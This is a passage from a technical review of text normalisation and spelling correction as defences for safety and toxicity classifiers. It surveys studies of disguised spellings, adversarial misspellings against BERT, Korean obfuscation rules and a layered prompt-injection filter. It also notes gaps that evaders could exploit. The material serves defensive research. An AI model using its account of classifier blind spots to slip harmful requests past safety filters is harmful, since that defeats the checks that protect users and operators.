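4. Otherwise, replace the extra punctuation with spaces, remove surplus spaces and join neighbouring single characters.

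*L.e.m.o.n* becomes *l e m o n* and then *lemon*. With a threshold of two marks, *don't* stays as it is.

The last step can lose the boundaries between words. *A l e m o n* becomes *alemon*, because the article is also a single letter. It also misses words split into longer pieces, such as *lem on*. A rule for joining longer pieces would be risky, because many ordinary adjacent words, such as *for* and *give*, also form a word when joined.

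Inserted spaces are much harder to repair than invisible characters. Deleting a zero-width space from an English word is always right, but an ordinary space might belong where it is. On one collection of hate speech, five classifiers averaged 74 on clean text. Invisible characters cut this to 47, and the normaliser restored it completely. Inserted spaces cut it to 48, and the normaliser raised it only to 52. For inserted punctuation, the normaliser raised the score from 48 to 58. Space repair worked better on a second collection, HateCheck, where it raised the average from 17 to 33, compared with 46 on clean text.

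This normaliser could restore letters hidden behind punctuation only in a fixed list of abusive terms that users often censor. It had no general rule for symbols that stand in for letters, so *tex7* stayed *tex7*. This limited its benefit on 98 disguised examples written by security specialists. Many of the examples used such symbols or typing errors, and the normaliser raised the average score by less than two points.

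### Repeated letters

English words hardly ever contain the same letter three times in a row, so a run of three or more is a reliable sign that someone has stretched the word. It is less certain how many of those letters belong in the original spelling. Cutting every run to one letter turns *coffffeee* into *cofe*, and cutting every run to two turns *lemooon* into *lemoon*.

A normaliser can shorten each run of repeated letters to one letter or two and look up the results in a dictionary. *Hellllooo* has two runs and therefore four candidates, *helo*, *hello*, *heloo* and *helloo*, of which only *hello* is a word. For *goood*, both *god* and *good* are words, so a lookup can't show which one was meant. The rule can't detect a letter that has only been doubled, as in *lemmon*, because correctly spelled words such as *summon* have the same pattern. A spelling corrector has to handle such cases.

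A normaliser that applies several of these rules should generally rejoin split words first, then convert digits to letters, then shorten repeated letters. Each zero in *g 0 0 d* looks like a number until the word is rejoined, and *so0on* has no run of three identical letters to shorten until the zero is converted to an *o*.

### Links, email addresses and numbers

If normalisation misspells a word in an ordinary sentence, the surrounding words usually help to show what was meant. They don't help with links, email addresses and numbers, where changing one character gives a different address or amount. Leetspeak reversal would turn *room 417* into *room ait*, and a repeat rule that also applied to digits would turn 1000 into 10. In a web address, *www* looks like a stretched letter and the full stops look like inserted punctuation.

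A normaliser should therefore find these strings first and copy them unchanged, as the one in *Baszta* does. But it will then also copy any disguised word that resembles an address. The builder can reduce these misses by protecting only strings with the complete form of an address, including a recognised ending such as *.org*.

### Keeping several readings

A filter can examine several versions of a text instead of committing to one guess. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a filter against prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an AI system will read. The filter prepares four versions of each input: the original, a normalised copy, a copy with repeated letters compressed, and a lower-case copy. It checks all four against 93 patterns, so a bad guess in one version does not hide a pattern that is visible in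 another.

Each extra view also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a classifier flagged 1% of harmless requests in each of four views, it could flag up to 4% overall. The total would usually be lower, because most harmless requests look much the same in every view. Four views of this kind would still include only one guess at *f1at*, which could be *flat* or *fiat*.

A probabilistic model can weigh all the guesses against each other. Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, built one for email, at a time when spammers disguised words such as *mortgage* to get past filters. It rests on a simple relationship:

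P(word | text) ∝ P(word) × P(text | word)

The first factor on the right is how common the word is. The second is how likely someone is to produce this text when writing or disguising that word.

A hidden Markov model treats the visible symbols as the product of a sequence of hidden states. Here the visible symbols are the characters in the email, and the hidden states are the letters the sender meant. Lee and Ng arranged a dictionary of 45,475 words as a tree in which words with the same beginning share a path, so *act*, *actor* and *action* all start with the same three states. At each point, the model can take one of these steps:

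- Move to the next letter and produce a character, either the letter itself or a stand-in such as 1 for *l*.
- Stay on the same letter and produce another character, which accounts for repeats and inserted symbols.
- Move to the next letter without producing anything, which accounts for dropped letters.
- End the word and begin another.

For an ordinary move to the next letter, the probability is

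P(next letter) = η × f(prefix plus that letter) / f(prefix)

where f is the total frequency of all words with that beginning, and η is the probability of moving on instead of staying. When the model multiplies these fractions along a path, each numerator cancels the next denominator. Apart from the factors of η, what remains is proportional to the frequency of the whole word.

The probabilities for stand-ins were harder to estimate because Lee and Ng had only 160 lines of spam paired with the correct text. They therefore based these probabilities on how similar two characters look and sound, which lets the model handle substitutions that never occurred in those lines. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method, then finds the most probable path through the tree without listing every path.

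The model restored 796 of 849 disguised words in real spam (93.8%). It restored 96% of words with inserted characters and 96% of those with altered spacing, but 91% of those with substituted characters, where it had to choose between letters.

Lee and Ng's totals imply that the model also got 210 of 3,956 undisguised words wrong, about one in nineteen. Rare words and names were affected most, because the model had to replace them with words from its dictionary: *panasonic* became *pan sonic* and *dieting* became *editing*. Letting the model spell out unknown words letter by letter reduced the 210 errors to 145, but it then restored 15 fewer disguised words.

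Lee and Ng considered the damage tolerable because spam filtering depends mostly on the spam words, and they never saw an innocent unknown word changed into a spam word. Such errors matter more for a safety classifier because it judges the whole request, and confusing "dieting" with "editing" changes what a question means.

The model was also slow. It processed 240 characters a second on the computers of the time, so a request of 2,000 characters would have taken more than eight seconds. According to slides from Virus Bulletin, a security publication and conference organiser, the method is accurate but too slow for company spam filters, while hand-written patterns are inaccurate and expensive to maintain. In *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*, Lee, Jeong and Choi later reduced the model's size by merging states that produce characters with the same probabilities.

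Lee and Ng's model also ignores neighbouring words when it chooses between dictionary entries. It would probably read *f1at* as *flat* before both *tyre* and *money*, since *flat* is much more common than *fiat*. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, added the missing context with BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Their method has three stages:

1. Compare each piece of text with every entry in BERT's vocabulary and convert the edit distances into probabilities, so that closer entries score higher. Do this for several ways of dividing the text, which keeps both *nowhere* and *now here* available.
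2. Hide one word at a time, have BERT predict it from the others, and multiply that prediction by the probability from the first stage. Repeat this across the sentence.
3. Use a second language model, an early version of GPT, to choose between the finished sentences.

On randomly chosen attacks, Keller and colleagues' method restored more sentences than a standard spellchecker or a neural network trained on typing errors. A version with some knowledge of the attacks, such as that an inserted symbol tends to recur within a word, performed about as well as 27 crowd workers. When they removed one component at a time, performance fell most without the edit distances. Context helps to choose between candidates, but it isn't enough without the evidence from the characters.

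The method's mistakes are harder to spot than a spellchecker's. It turned a heavily damaged version of *two large dogs running in some grass* into *to the dogs running in the grass*, which is mostly sensible English but omits the number and size of the dogs. It also introduced slightly more errors into clean sentences than the spellchecker did.

### Six attacks on a Polish classifier

*Baszta*, by Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (August 2026), reports the most detailed test of such rules in front of a safety classifier. The classifier has 124 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and it classifies each text separately for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The normaliser in front of it uses only rules and needed no training.

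They applied six attacks to 520 Polish prompts and measured the classifier's macro F1 and flip rate. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories, and it was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts. The flip rate is the share of the classifier's decisions that an attack changed.

| Attack | Macro F1 without normaliser | Macro F1 with normaliser | Flip rate without | Flip rate with |
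|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Mean | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

On average, the normaliser recovered about three-quarters of the lost macro F1. It completely reversed the look-alike attack, which is possible because a Cyrillic letter inside a Polish word has only one sensible reading. Repeated letters lowered macro F1 the most, and the normaliser recovered 90% of that loss. It recovered 69% of the loss from leetspeak, the lowest share among the four single attacks it tried to reverse. This is consistent with the fact that a digit can stand for more than one letter.

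Combined attacks were the hardest to reverse, with only about half the loss recovered. One likely reason is that each rule matches a clean pattern, which a second change to the text can break.

The normaliser is designed not to restore missing accents. In Polish, *sad* is an orchard and *sąd* is a court, but *sąd* without its accent is also spelled *sad*, so restoring the accent means guessing which word was meant. Restoring accents would also have gained little, because removing them changed only 2.6% of decisions and the classifier had seen text without accents during training.

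The classifier's training data also included look-alikes and leetspeak. These three attacks changed fewer decisions than inserted spaces or repeated letters, which were not in the training data, so the "without normaliser" columns already include some protection from training. The developers also reversed transformations they had applied themselves, and an outsider's version of the same attack could look different.

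Macro F1 is unstable on these prompts because it gives each category equal weight, though 505 of the 520 prompts are labelled as crime and only four as vulgar. A change in one or two vulgar prompts can move the average noticeably. The flip rate is steadier because it is calculated over all 2,600 decisions.

Neither measure shows how the normaliser affects harmless requests, because the set contains no safe text. The developers had chosen thresholds at which the classifier flagged 5.5% of safe text from another source, but did not report how the normaliser changes that figure. Their evaluation would therefore not have detected a rule that mangled product codes or joined the wrong words in harmless requests.

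### Korean disguises that a table cannot undo

Korean shows how far disguise can go beyond swapping one character for another. Its alphabet, Hangeul, groups letters into square blocks, each of which is a syllable with a consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. Writers can alter a block's sound, shape or position and still be understood. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, collected disguised text from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps and derived 17 rules from it, in five groups:

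- **Sound:** 한국인 ("Korean person") becomes 헌쿡인, which sounds similar.
- **Shape:** 야구 ("baseball") becomes OF구, in which two Latin letters imitate a Korean block.
- **Other languages:** 부탁해 ("please") becomes 구다사이, the Japanese *kudasai* written in Korean letters.
- **Order and spacing:** 외국여행 ("foreign travel") becomes 외여국행, with two syllables swapped.
- **Symbols:** hearts, brackets and emoticons appear around or between words.

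A substitution table can handle the baseball example but is not enough for the others. Reversing a change of sound requires a model of pronunciation, and often several spellings fit. Recognising *kudasai* requires some Japanese. The swapped syllables contain no wrong characters, so a table has nothing to replace. Another shape rule turns a word upside down, which changes both blocks and reverses their order, so 눈물 ("tears") becomes 룸곡.

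The researchers used the rules to build KOTOX, a dataset of 6,882 pairs of neutral and abusive sentences, each disguised with two, three or four rules. A multilingual classifier they had trained on undisguised Korean scored an F1 of 95 on plain sentences and 54 on disguised ones.

They then asked language models to restore the neutral sentences. The table gives chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short character sequences the output shares with the original.

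| Model | Instructions only | With five examples | After training on KOTOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 15 | 19 | 36 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 8 | 14 | 34 |
| Bllossom | 14 | 21 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 53 | – |

Three native speakers averaged 82 on 500 of the test sentences, so people could still largely understand the disguised text. Newer models would probably do better than the ones tested. On 144 real disguised reviews, the three trained models scored between 22 and 31, lower than on KOTOX but higher than without the training.

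Success depended on how much of the original text each rule left in place. Trained Qwen2.5 scored 53 on sentences with inserted opening consonants and 49 on sentences with altered spacing, both of which kept all the original letters. It scored 37 on sentences with reordered syllables, whose order it rarely changed, and 35 on sentences with blocks broken up and rebuilt from foreign characters.

A disguise that confuses a classifier can still be easy to undo. HateBERT, an English classifier retrained on KOTOX, erred most often on sentences with inserted symbols (36%) and altered order or spacing (35%), compared with 27% for changes of sound. Yet Qwen2.5 removed inserted symbols almost perfectly, unless they split a word. A simple rule that strips symbols may therefore help a classifier considerably, even when the normaliser can't restore the rest of the sentence.

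For the remaining disguises, a language model is riskier than rules. Only 1% of Qwen2.5's outputs still contained disguised characters, but not all of the others were correct. When the model could not recover a word, it usually made up a replacement and wrote fluent Korean, in one case turning *seafood* into *beef*. A failed rule tends to leave visibly garbled text, which a classifier might learn to use as a warning sign. The model's made-up replacements remove that sign, because the classifier receives a normal sentence with a different meaning.

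## Correcting spelling before classification

Rules can rejoin a split word or shorten a stretched one, but they can't repair *lemmon* or *posion*, which contain only ordinary letters and no suspicious pattern. A spelling corrector searches a dictionary for words that resemble the typed one, picks the most likely one and decides whether the evidence justifies a change. Search companies have tuned these steps for cooperative users, so a corrector copied from a search engine may be poorly suited to a safety filter.

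### Finding candidates

Correctors usually measure how similar two strings are by edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions, substitutions or swaps needed to turn one into the other. *Posion* is one swap away from *poison*, one substitution from *potion* and two insertions from *position*. Most accidental errors are small. *LipSpell* (Araujo, 2026) cites a 1964 finding that a single edit accounts for more than 80% of typing errors.

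The simplest way to find candidates is to generate every string within a certain edit distance of the word and look each one up. A word of n letters has n possible deletions, n − 1 swaps, 25n substitutions and 26(n + 1) insertions. For *posion* that makes 343 strings, including some duplicates. Applying a second edit to each gives more than 100,000 strings, nearly all meaningless.

SymSpell, an algorithm from 2012, avoids most of this work by using only deletions:

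1. In advance, delete up to two letters from every dictionary word in every possible way, and store each result with the word it came from.
2. Delete up to two letters from the typed word in the same way.
3. Treat any dictionary word that shares a result with the typed word as a candidate.
4. Calculate the true edit distance to each candidate and discard those that are too far away.

Deleting the *s* from *posion* leaves *poion*. Deleting the *s* from *poison* or the *t* from *potion* leaves the same string, so the index finds both words. Deleting the *ti* from *position* leaves *posion* itself, so the index finds that word too. A six-letter word now needs at most 22 lookups, but the index is much larger.

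A limit of two edits is loose for short words, since two edits can replace half of a four-letter word. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024), a study of toxicity in online comments, used SymSpell with this limit and found that short misspelt words were more likely than longer ones to be changed into unrelated words. The same limit is too strict for some phonetic spellings, such as *nite*, which is three edits from *night*.

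Araujo's corrector therefore adds a second index based on pronunciation. Its first choice was right for 77.3% of misspellings by learners of English, compared with 72.8% for Aspell, a standard spellchecker. On a harder collection of schoolchildren's errors, the figures were 32.0% and 26.7%. Those children were trying to spell correctly, so someone who misspells words deliberately could get many of them past a corrector that considers one word at a time.

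### Choosing between candidates

The classic rule for choosing treats the typed string as a correct word that has passed through a noisy channel, such as a careless typist. Given the typed string x, the corrector picks the word w that maximises

P(w) × P(x | w)

As in Lee and Ng's spam model, the first factor is how common the word is and the second is how likely someone is to type x for it. With illustrative numbers for *posion*, the calculation looks like this:

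| Candidate w | P(w) | Chance of typing *posion* for w | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *poison* | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 |
| *position* | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.000000002 |
| *potion* | 0.000002 | 0.0001 | 0.0000000002 |

The misspelling *posion* is five times as likely to be a typo for *poison* as for *position*. *Position* is twenty times as common a word, but people swap two neighbouring letters far more often than they leave out two.

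Now suppose the corrector learned its word frequencies from a recruitment site, where *position* is ten times more common. Its product rises to 0.00000002, twice that of *poison*, so the corrector chooses *position* and the filter never receives *poison*. With these error probabilities, this happens whenever *position* is more than 100 times as common as *poison*. Araujo gives a real example from Portuguese, in which the misspelling *albun* is two edits from both *álbum* and *algum* ("some"), but *algum* is much more frequent.

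Even after that change, *poison* still has about a one-in-three chance of being the intended word. A corrector that returns only its first choice discards this information. That matters little for a search engine, but a safety classifier might well flag a request with a one-in-three chance of mentioning poison, depending on the rest of the sentence.

The rule can also make a harmless question look harmful. With the original numbers, it changes *posion* to *poison* in a question about the best *posion* for sleeping with a sore shoulder, where the user meant *position*. The corrector can usually avoid this by replacing P(w) with the probability of w given the neighbouring words.

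Developers estimate P(x | w), the probability of typing x when w is intended, from accidental errors, so it is less reliable when the error is deliberate. Someone evading the classifier also chooses the surrounding words, so the context is not independent evidence of the intended word.

### Learning from query logs

A dictionary is a poor guide to what people search for. It may not contain *amd*, the name of a chip company, and it can't show that *golf war* should be *gulf war*, since *golf* is a word. Cucerzan and Brill therefore estimated their probabilities mainly from a log of web searches, where any string that people typed often enough could serve as a correction.

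The log also supplies the intermediate spellings that let the system correct a query in several steps, as it did with *anol scwartegger*. In each round, the system divides the query into single words and pairs of words, finds similar strings in the log and searches for the most probable sequence. It then repeats the process on the result until nothing changes. To limit wrong corrections, the system does not change dictionary words in the first round and never changes two neighbouring dictionary words in the same round.

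They tested it on 1,044 queries, of which two annotators had judged 864 to be valid and corrected the other 180.

| Rounds of correction | Misspelt queries corrected as the annotators did | Valid queries left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.2% | 88.0% |
| Two | 66.7% | 84.4% |
| Until nothing changes | 67.2% | 84.8% |

The full system proposed an alternative for 131 valid queries, or 15%. Cucerzan and Brill accepted this because they cared more about catching misspellings. Someone who searches for *cowboy robes* can ignore a suggestion of *cowboy ropes*, but a normaliser in front of a classifier makes the change without giving the user a chance to reject it.

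Most of the system's ability to correct misspellings came from the log. Weighting every kind of edit equally reduced the share of misspelt queries it corrected only from 67.2% to 66.1%, while removing the statistics on pairs of words reduced it to 41.7%. With more months of log data, the system corrected more misspellings but also changed more valid queries.

This reliance on popularity is a problem for a filter. Harmful requests are a small part of any log, and their most specific words are rare, so the system tends to choose popular words with similar spellings instead. In a query about a Chinese port, it changed *porat* to *pirate*.

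### Why current search correctors hold back

In *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries*, Garg, Tandon and colleagues (2026) describe Amazon's corrector, a small neural network that reads a query and writes out a corrected version. They trained it on artificially misspelt catalogue titles and about 3 million real corrections, and included correct titles so that it would learn to leave them unchanged. Their test set had 1,618 queries, of which 28.7% were already correct.

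| System | Misspelt queries it changed | Correct queries it left alone | All queries exactly right | Character error rate | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymSpell | 84% | 65% | 22% | 26% | Under 1 ms |
| Claude Haiku, a general language model | 99% | 53% | 48% | 27% | About 800 ms |
| Amazon's corrector | 72% | 88% | 41% | 12% | Under 4 ms |

Claude Haiku got the most queries exactly right, but its mistakes were larger. It often expanded a short query into a much longer guess at what the person meant. Amazon's corrector tried to correct only 71.98% of misspelt queries. Garg and colleagues say this caution is deliberate, because over-correction harms users more than under-correction. They also keep a file of popular queries with verified corrections, which prevents the model from miscorrecting common searches.

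*GUIDE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts which characters a corrector can output, rather than how often it makes corrections. Its system for Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, replaces each character with a code shared by all characters that have the same pronunciation, ignoring tone. A neural network then reconstructs the most likely characters from the codes. A second model does the same with groups of characters that look alike, and the system keeps whichever result differs less from the original query. The output always has as many characters as the input.

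In a ten-day trial on live traffic, GUIDE reduced the misspelling rate in Kuaishou's search suggestions to 0.40%, from 2.01% with the previous corrector, a fine-tuned language model. But GUIDE favours popular phrases, because its training gives more weight to frequent and recent queries. For example, it changed 播音苏杨, which appears to contain the name Su Yang, to 播音素养 ("broadcasting skills"), which sounds the same apart from the tones. It also cannot repair inserted, missing or split characters.

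Limiting corrections to similar sounds and shapes suits a filter fairly well, because evaders have to stay readable and many disguises therefore keep the sound or look of the original. The limit also stops the corrector from inventing a new sentence. A filter would need other tools for inserted and missing letters, which GUIDE also recommends handling separately.

Amazon's caution suits a filter less well, because an evader can use any misspelling that the corrector leaves alone. Wrong corrections also have different effects in search and filtering. Changing *robes* to *ropes* annoys a shopper but rarely affects a safety classifier, whereas changing *poison* to *position*, or the reverse, can determine the classifier's result. A filter can therefore tolerate many wrong corrections as long as they don't remove or create a word the classifier relies on. The usual accuracy scores for correctors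 don't separate these harmful errors from harmless ones.

Amazon's file of verified corrections is easier to adapt, because the builder of a safety filter could replace the popular search queries in it with rare dangerous terms and their known misspellings.

### When a language model does the correcting

A large language model can use the context of the whole request, but it tends to change too much. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of errors in Chinese professional writing, found that language models' corrections were less precise in texts with few errors, where the models made unnecessary changes. Many requests to an assistant contain few or no errors, so a filter would often use the model where it is least precise. Correcting a text twice made the over-correction worse, which suggests that such a corrector would fail the idempotence test.

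One remedy for over-correction is to generate several corrected versions and keep only the edits that enough of them share. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found that this reduced over-correction and made results more stable across prompts. The study did not address errors that remain uncorrected. Voting could leave more of these in the text a filter receives, because an unusually disguised word might be corrected in only one version, and the vote would then discard that correction.

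Spelling correction can also change the meaning of heavily damaged text. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) ran a Korean grammar corrector on exam questions with simulated typing errors. The corrector repaired a question about tangible assets but left the errors in one about stock dividends. It turned a badly damaged question about accounting information into a fluent question about information that didn't mention accounting.

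Some of the errors are hard to detect because they produce real Korean syllables. Dropping one letter from 감기 ("a cold") gives 가기 ("going"). Lee and Lee give examples but no success rates for the corrector, so their study doesn't show how often each outcome occurs. They conclude that correcting text before a language model reads it is not a stable solution.

### Rare drugs, chemicals and slang

The names of drugs and chemicals are often the most informative words in a dangerous request, and a frequency-based corrector is especially likely to lose them. Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, designed a corrector for medical abstracts around this risk. For a typed word t, it gives each candidate c the score

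s(c) = λ₁ log P(c) + λ₂ log P(c | previous word) + λ₃ log P(next word | c) − α × distance(t, c)

This resembles the noisy-channel rule in logarithms, with context added and a fixed penalty for each edit. The λs and α set the weight of each kind of evidence. The corrector changes the word only if the best candidate c* beats the original by a margin δ:

s(c*) − s(t) ≥ δ

The corrector requires a larger margin before changing words already in its vocabulary. It does not change words of three letters or fewer, abbreviations in capitals, or identifiers such as *IL-6*, the name of a protein. It still corrects *remdesivlr* to *remdesivir*, an antiviral drug, because the evidence for that correction is strong.

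On 2,104 hand-checked cases, the corrector fixed 94.6% of the artificial errors and made no harmful changes to the correct words. Hassan and colleagues then measured its effect on a classifier that sorts abstracts by topic from their word counts. Simulated scanning errors lowered the classifier's macro F1 from 0.7732 to 0.7654, and the corrector raised it to 0.7717, recovering about 80% of a very small loss. In a separate test on 103 abstracts, correction gave no clear benefit to BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text.

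These results show that a corrector can be useful and careful when errors are accidental. But each exemption also makes deliberate evasion easier, because the corrector leaves a disguised word unchanged if it is short enough or looks like an identifier.

Another precaution is to add drug names, chemicals and slang to the dictionary, so that the corrector leaves the correct spellings alone and can restore misspelt ones. But Cucerzan and Brill warn that a very large dictionary hides errors, because more typing mistakes match a real word. Once the dictionary contains *ester*, a type of chemical compound, a simple lookup no longer catches *ester eggs* as a misspelling of *Easter eggs*.

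Slang changes too quickly for a fixed word list. In *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) added to their corrector's vocabulary any word that appeared more than five times in their training tweets, which preserved abbreviations such as *tmr* (tomorrow). The corrector still changed *kys* (kill yourself) to *keys*, and a hate-speech classifier then misjudged the tweet. It also changed *nsw* to *new*. Exempting three-letter words would have prevented both errors, but it would also have left every three-letter disguised word uncorrected.

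### Chosen errors against a sentiment classifier

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton ran the best-known test of spelling correction as a defence. They searched for the single error that would make a classifier fail, rather than adding errors at random. Their main classifier was BERT, trained to label film reviews as positive or negative.

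Their program could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It left the first and last letters of each word alone, along with common function words and anything shorter than four letters. It tried every permitted edit until the label changed. A review counted as correct only if the classifier got it right after every edit:

robustness = average over reviews of the minimum, over all permitted edits, of [1 if the label is right, 0 if it is wrong]

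One edit per review lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, which is worse than guessing, and two edits lowered it to 24.6%. In a sample of 50 edited reviews that had fooled the classifier, 48 still conveyed the original sentiment to people.

The defence was a word recogniser, a separate neural network that read each review first and passed its output to the classifier. It represented each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. *Poison* and *posion* both start with p, end with n and have two o's, an i and an s in between, so the recogniser received the same input for each. It then used the rest of the sentence to predict the correct word. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews with artificial errors of the same four kinds.

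The recogniser knew only 10,000 words, so they compared three ways of handling the rest:

- **Leave it:** pass the unknown word on as typed.
- **Ask a larger model:** use a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, trained on a larger collection of reviews.
- **Replace it:** put *a* in its place, since *a* is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.

They also tested After the Deadline, the best free spelling corrector they could find. To get the word error rates in the table, they ran a separate test in which they misspelt nearly every longer word, and measured the share of words that each corrector got wrong.

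| Defence in front of BERT | Word error rate | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, leave unknown words | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, ask a larger model | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, replace with *a* | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

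After the Deadline recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to one edit, and the best recogniser recovered about two-thirds. Training BERT on altered reviews raised its accuracy under attack only to 47.0%. When the recogniser replaced unknown words with *a*, it worked perfectly against swaps, as its input design would suggest. Accuracy was lower against added letters, at 78.0%.

Correction therefore helped a lot, but an attacker could still change the result with one edit for about 15% of the reviews that the protected classifier had labelled correctly. The attacker was also fairly restricted, and the recogniser had trained on the same kinds of edit. Later work on robust encodings, which map similar spellings to one code, gave this corrector a stronger test.

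### Why the most accurate corrector was not the most robust

The recogniser that consulted a larger model made the fewest mistakes, with a word error rate of 6.9%. But the one that replaced unknown words with *a* protected BERT better, despite an error rate of 10.6%. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, the number of different outputs that a corrector gives for altered copies of one sentence, as a share of the copies. For a sentence s with altered copies s₁ to sₙ, and a corrector W, it is

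sensitivity = average over sentences of [number of different outputs among W(s₁), …, W(sₙ)] / n

Two outputs count as different only if the classifier receives them as different inputs.

Suppose someone misspells a word in twenty ways. Corrector A restores it seventeen times and leaves the other three misspellings unchanged, which gives four different outputs from twenty inputs, a sensitivity of 20%. Corrector B restores it fifteen times and returns the word *a* for the other five. It makes more errors but produces only two different outputs, so its sensitivity is 10%.

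The number of different wrong outputs a corrector can produce matters because an attacker needs only one that fools the classifier. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, three would give the attacker a 14% chance of success and fifteen would give 54%. A corrector that makes the same mistake every time may be wrong more often but still give the attacker fewer chances.

In front of models that read letters or pieces of words, the recogniser's sensitivity was 30.3% when it left unknown words alone, 14.7% when it consulted the larger model and 11.3% when it used *a*. The less sensitive the recogniser was, the more robust it made BERT.

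The effect was clearer with a simpler classifier that reads only whole words and treats all unknown words alike. Leaving unknown words alone therefore gave the same low sensitivity as replacing them with *a*. The larger model turned some misspellings into different known words, which raised the sensitivity to 13.1%. Under a one-edit attack, accuracy was 59.6% with the larger model, even though it was the most accurate corrector, and 63.2% with either of the other versions.

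A corrector needs both low sensitivity and enough of the original text for the classifier to use. Replacing every word with *a* would prevent an attacker from changing the corrector's output by misspelling words, but it would also remove the information the classifier needs. Replacing only unknown words works for film reviews because the sentiment usually depends on common words such as *beautiful* or *dull*, and a review often contains several of them.

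The unknown word may be the one that makes a request dangerous. Colchicine, for example, is a gout medicine that is toxic in overdose. If its name is missing from the vocabulary, *how much colchicine is fatal* becomes *how much a is fatal*. The remaining words may still raise suspicion there, but not in a question about where to buy the drug. An evader wouldn't need to disguise such a term, because the normaliser would delete it.

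The problem was milder in a second experiment, where BERT had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, which often depends on names. Replacing unknown words with *a* lowered its accuracy on 200 unaltered examples from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser replaced some correctly spelt names. Leaving unknown words unchanged kept accuracy at 89.0% and gave 84.5% under a one-edit attack, compared with 82.5% with *a*. The best way to handle unknown words therefore depends on how much the task relies on rare words.

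### Tests on toxic text

Few studies have tested a general spelling corrector in front of a toxicity classifier. No published test appears to measure how spelling correction affects a current safety classifier on both harmful and harmless requests.

Gong and colleagues took 2,380 comments that Google's Perspective system had scored as toxic and misspelt the word that contributed most to each score, which lowered the scores by 32%. Their corrector finds the dictionary words with the smallest edit distance from the misspelling and chooses the one that best fits the surrounding words. It judges fit by representing each word as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word, and checking how closely a weighted sum of the surrounding words' vectors can approximate each candidate's vector.

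Gong and colleagues' corrector restored 84% of the altered words. Ekphrasis, a tool for social media text, restored 71%, the spellchecker PyEnchant 48% and a corrector based on Google search 32%. A wrong correction can hide evidence, as when Ekphrasis changed *ahte groups*, a misspelling of *hate groups*, to *ate groups*. The Google tool left the misspelling unchanged. Toxicity scores were closer to the originals after correction with Gong and colleagues' tool than with the others.

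They then tried real misspellings, using 571 tweets and a hate-speech classifier. Their corrector raised the average F1 from 0.727 to 0.737, and the other three correctors didn't change it. Recall for racist tweets rose from 62% to 68%, but F1 for sexist tweets fell slightly, partly because of errors such as *keys*. A gain of 0.01 on 571 tweets could be due to chance. The benefit was probably smaller than in the artificial test because many real misspellings affect words that don't determine the label.

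Ye, Le and Lee (2023) collected more realistic disguised spellings in *NoisyHate*. They took spellings that people had used on social media, inserted one into each toxic comment in a set, and kept the 1,339 comments that crowd workers judged convincing. They then measured how often four correctors restored the original word.

| Corrector | Repeated letters | Missing letters | Digits and symbols | Mixed capitals | Overall |
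|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search suggestions | 70% | 75% | 32% | 93% | 75.5% |
| pyspellchecker | 54% | 48% | 81% | 95% | 72.8% |
| Bing | 41% | 53% | 43% | 94% | 63.3% |
| NeuSpell, a neural corrector | 29% | 55% | 45% | 87% | 58.3% |

Mixed capitals, which lower-casing alone can fix, inflate the overall figures. No corrector was best at everything. Pyspellchecker, which uses only word frequency and edit distance, did better overall than Bing and NeuSpell, which also use context. Ye and colleagues suggest that Pyspellchecker benefited from always returning its most likely correction, while the others made none when their confidence was low. This is further evidence that the caution of search correctors is a disadvantage against deliberate disguises.

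With the same disguises, Perspective detected 67% of the toxic comments, down from 81%. But Ye and colleagues didn't run the classifiers on the corrected versions, so their results don't show how much of the drop in detection the corrections would reverse. All the comments were toxic, so the test couldn't reveal false alarms either.

The Korean study by Lee and colleagues has the same gap, since it treats restoring disguised text and detecting abuse as separate tasks. *PL-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for Polish safety classifiers, could be used to test the two together. It has 900 test items, 200 of them safe, and a second copy of all 900 with typing errors, scanning errors and altered accents. A builder could run a corrector on both copies and compare the classifier's decisions before and after correction.

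## Stemming, and grouping words so that typos do not matter

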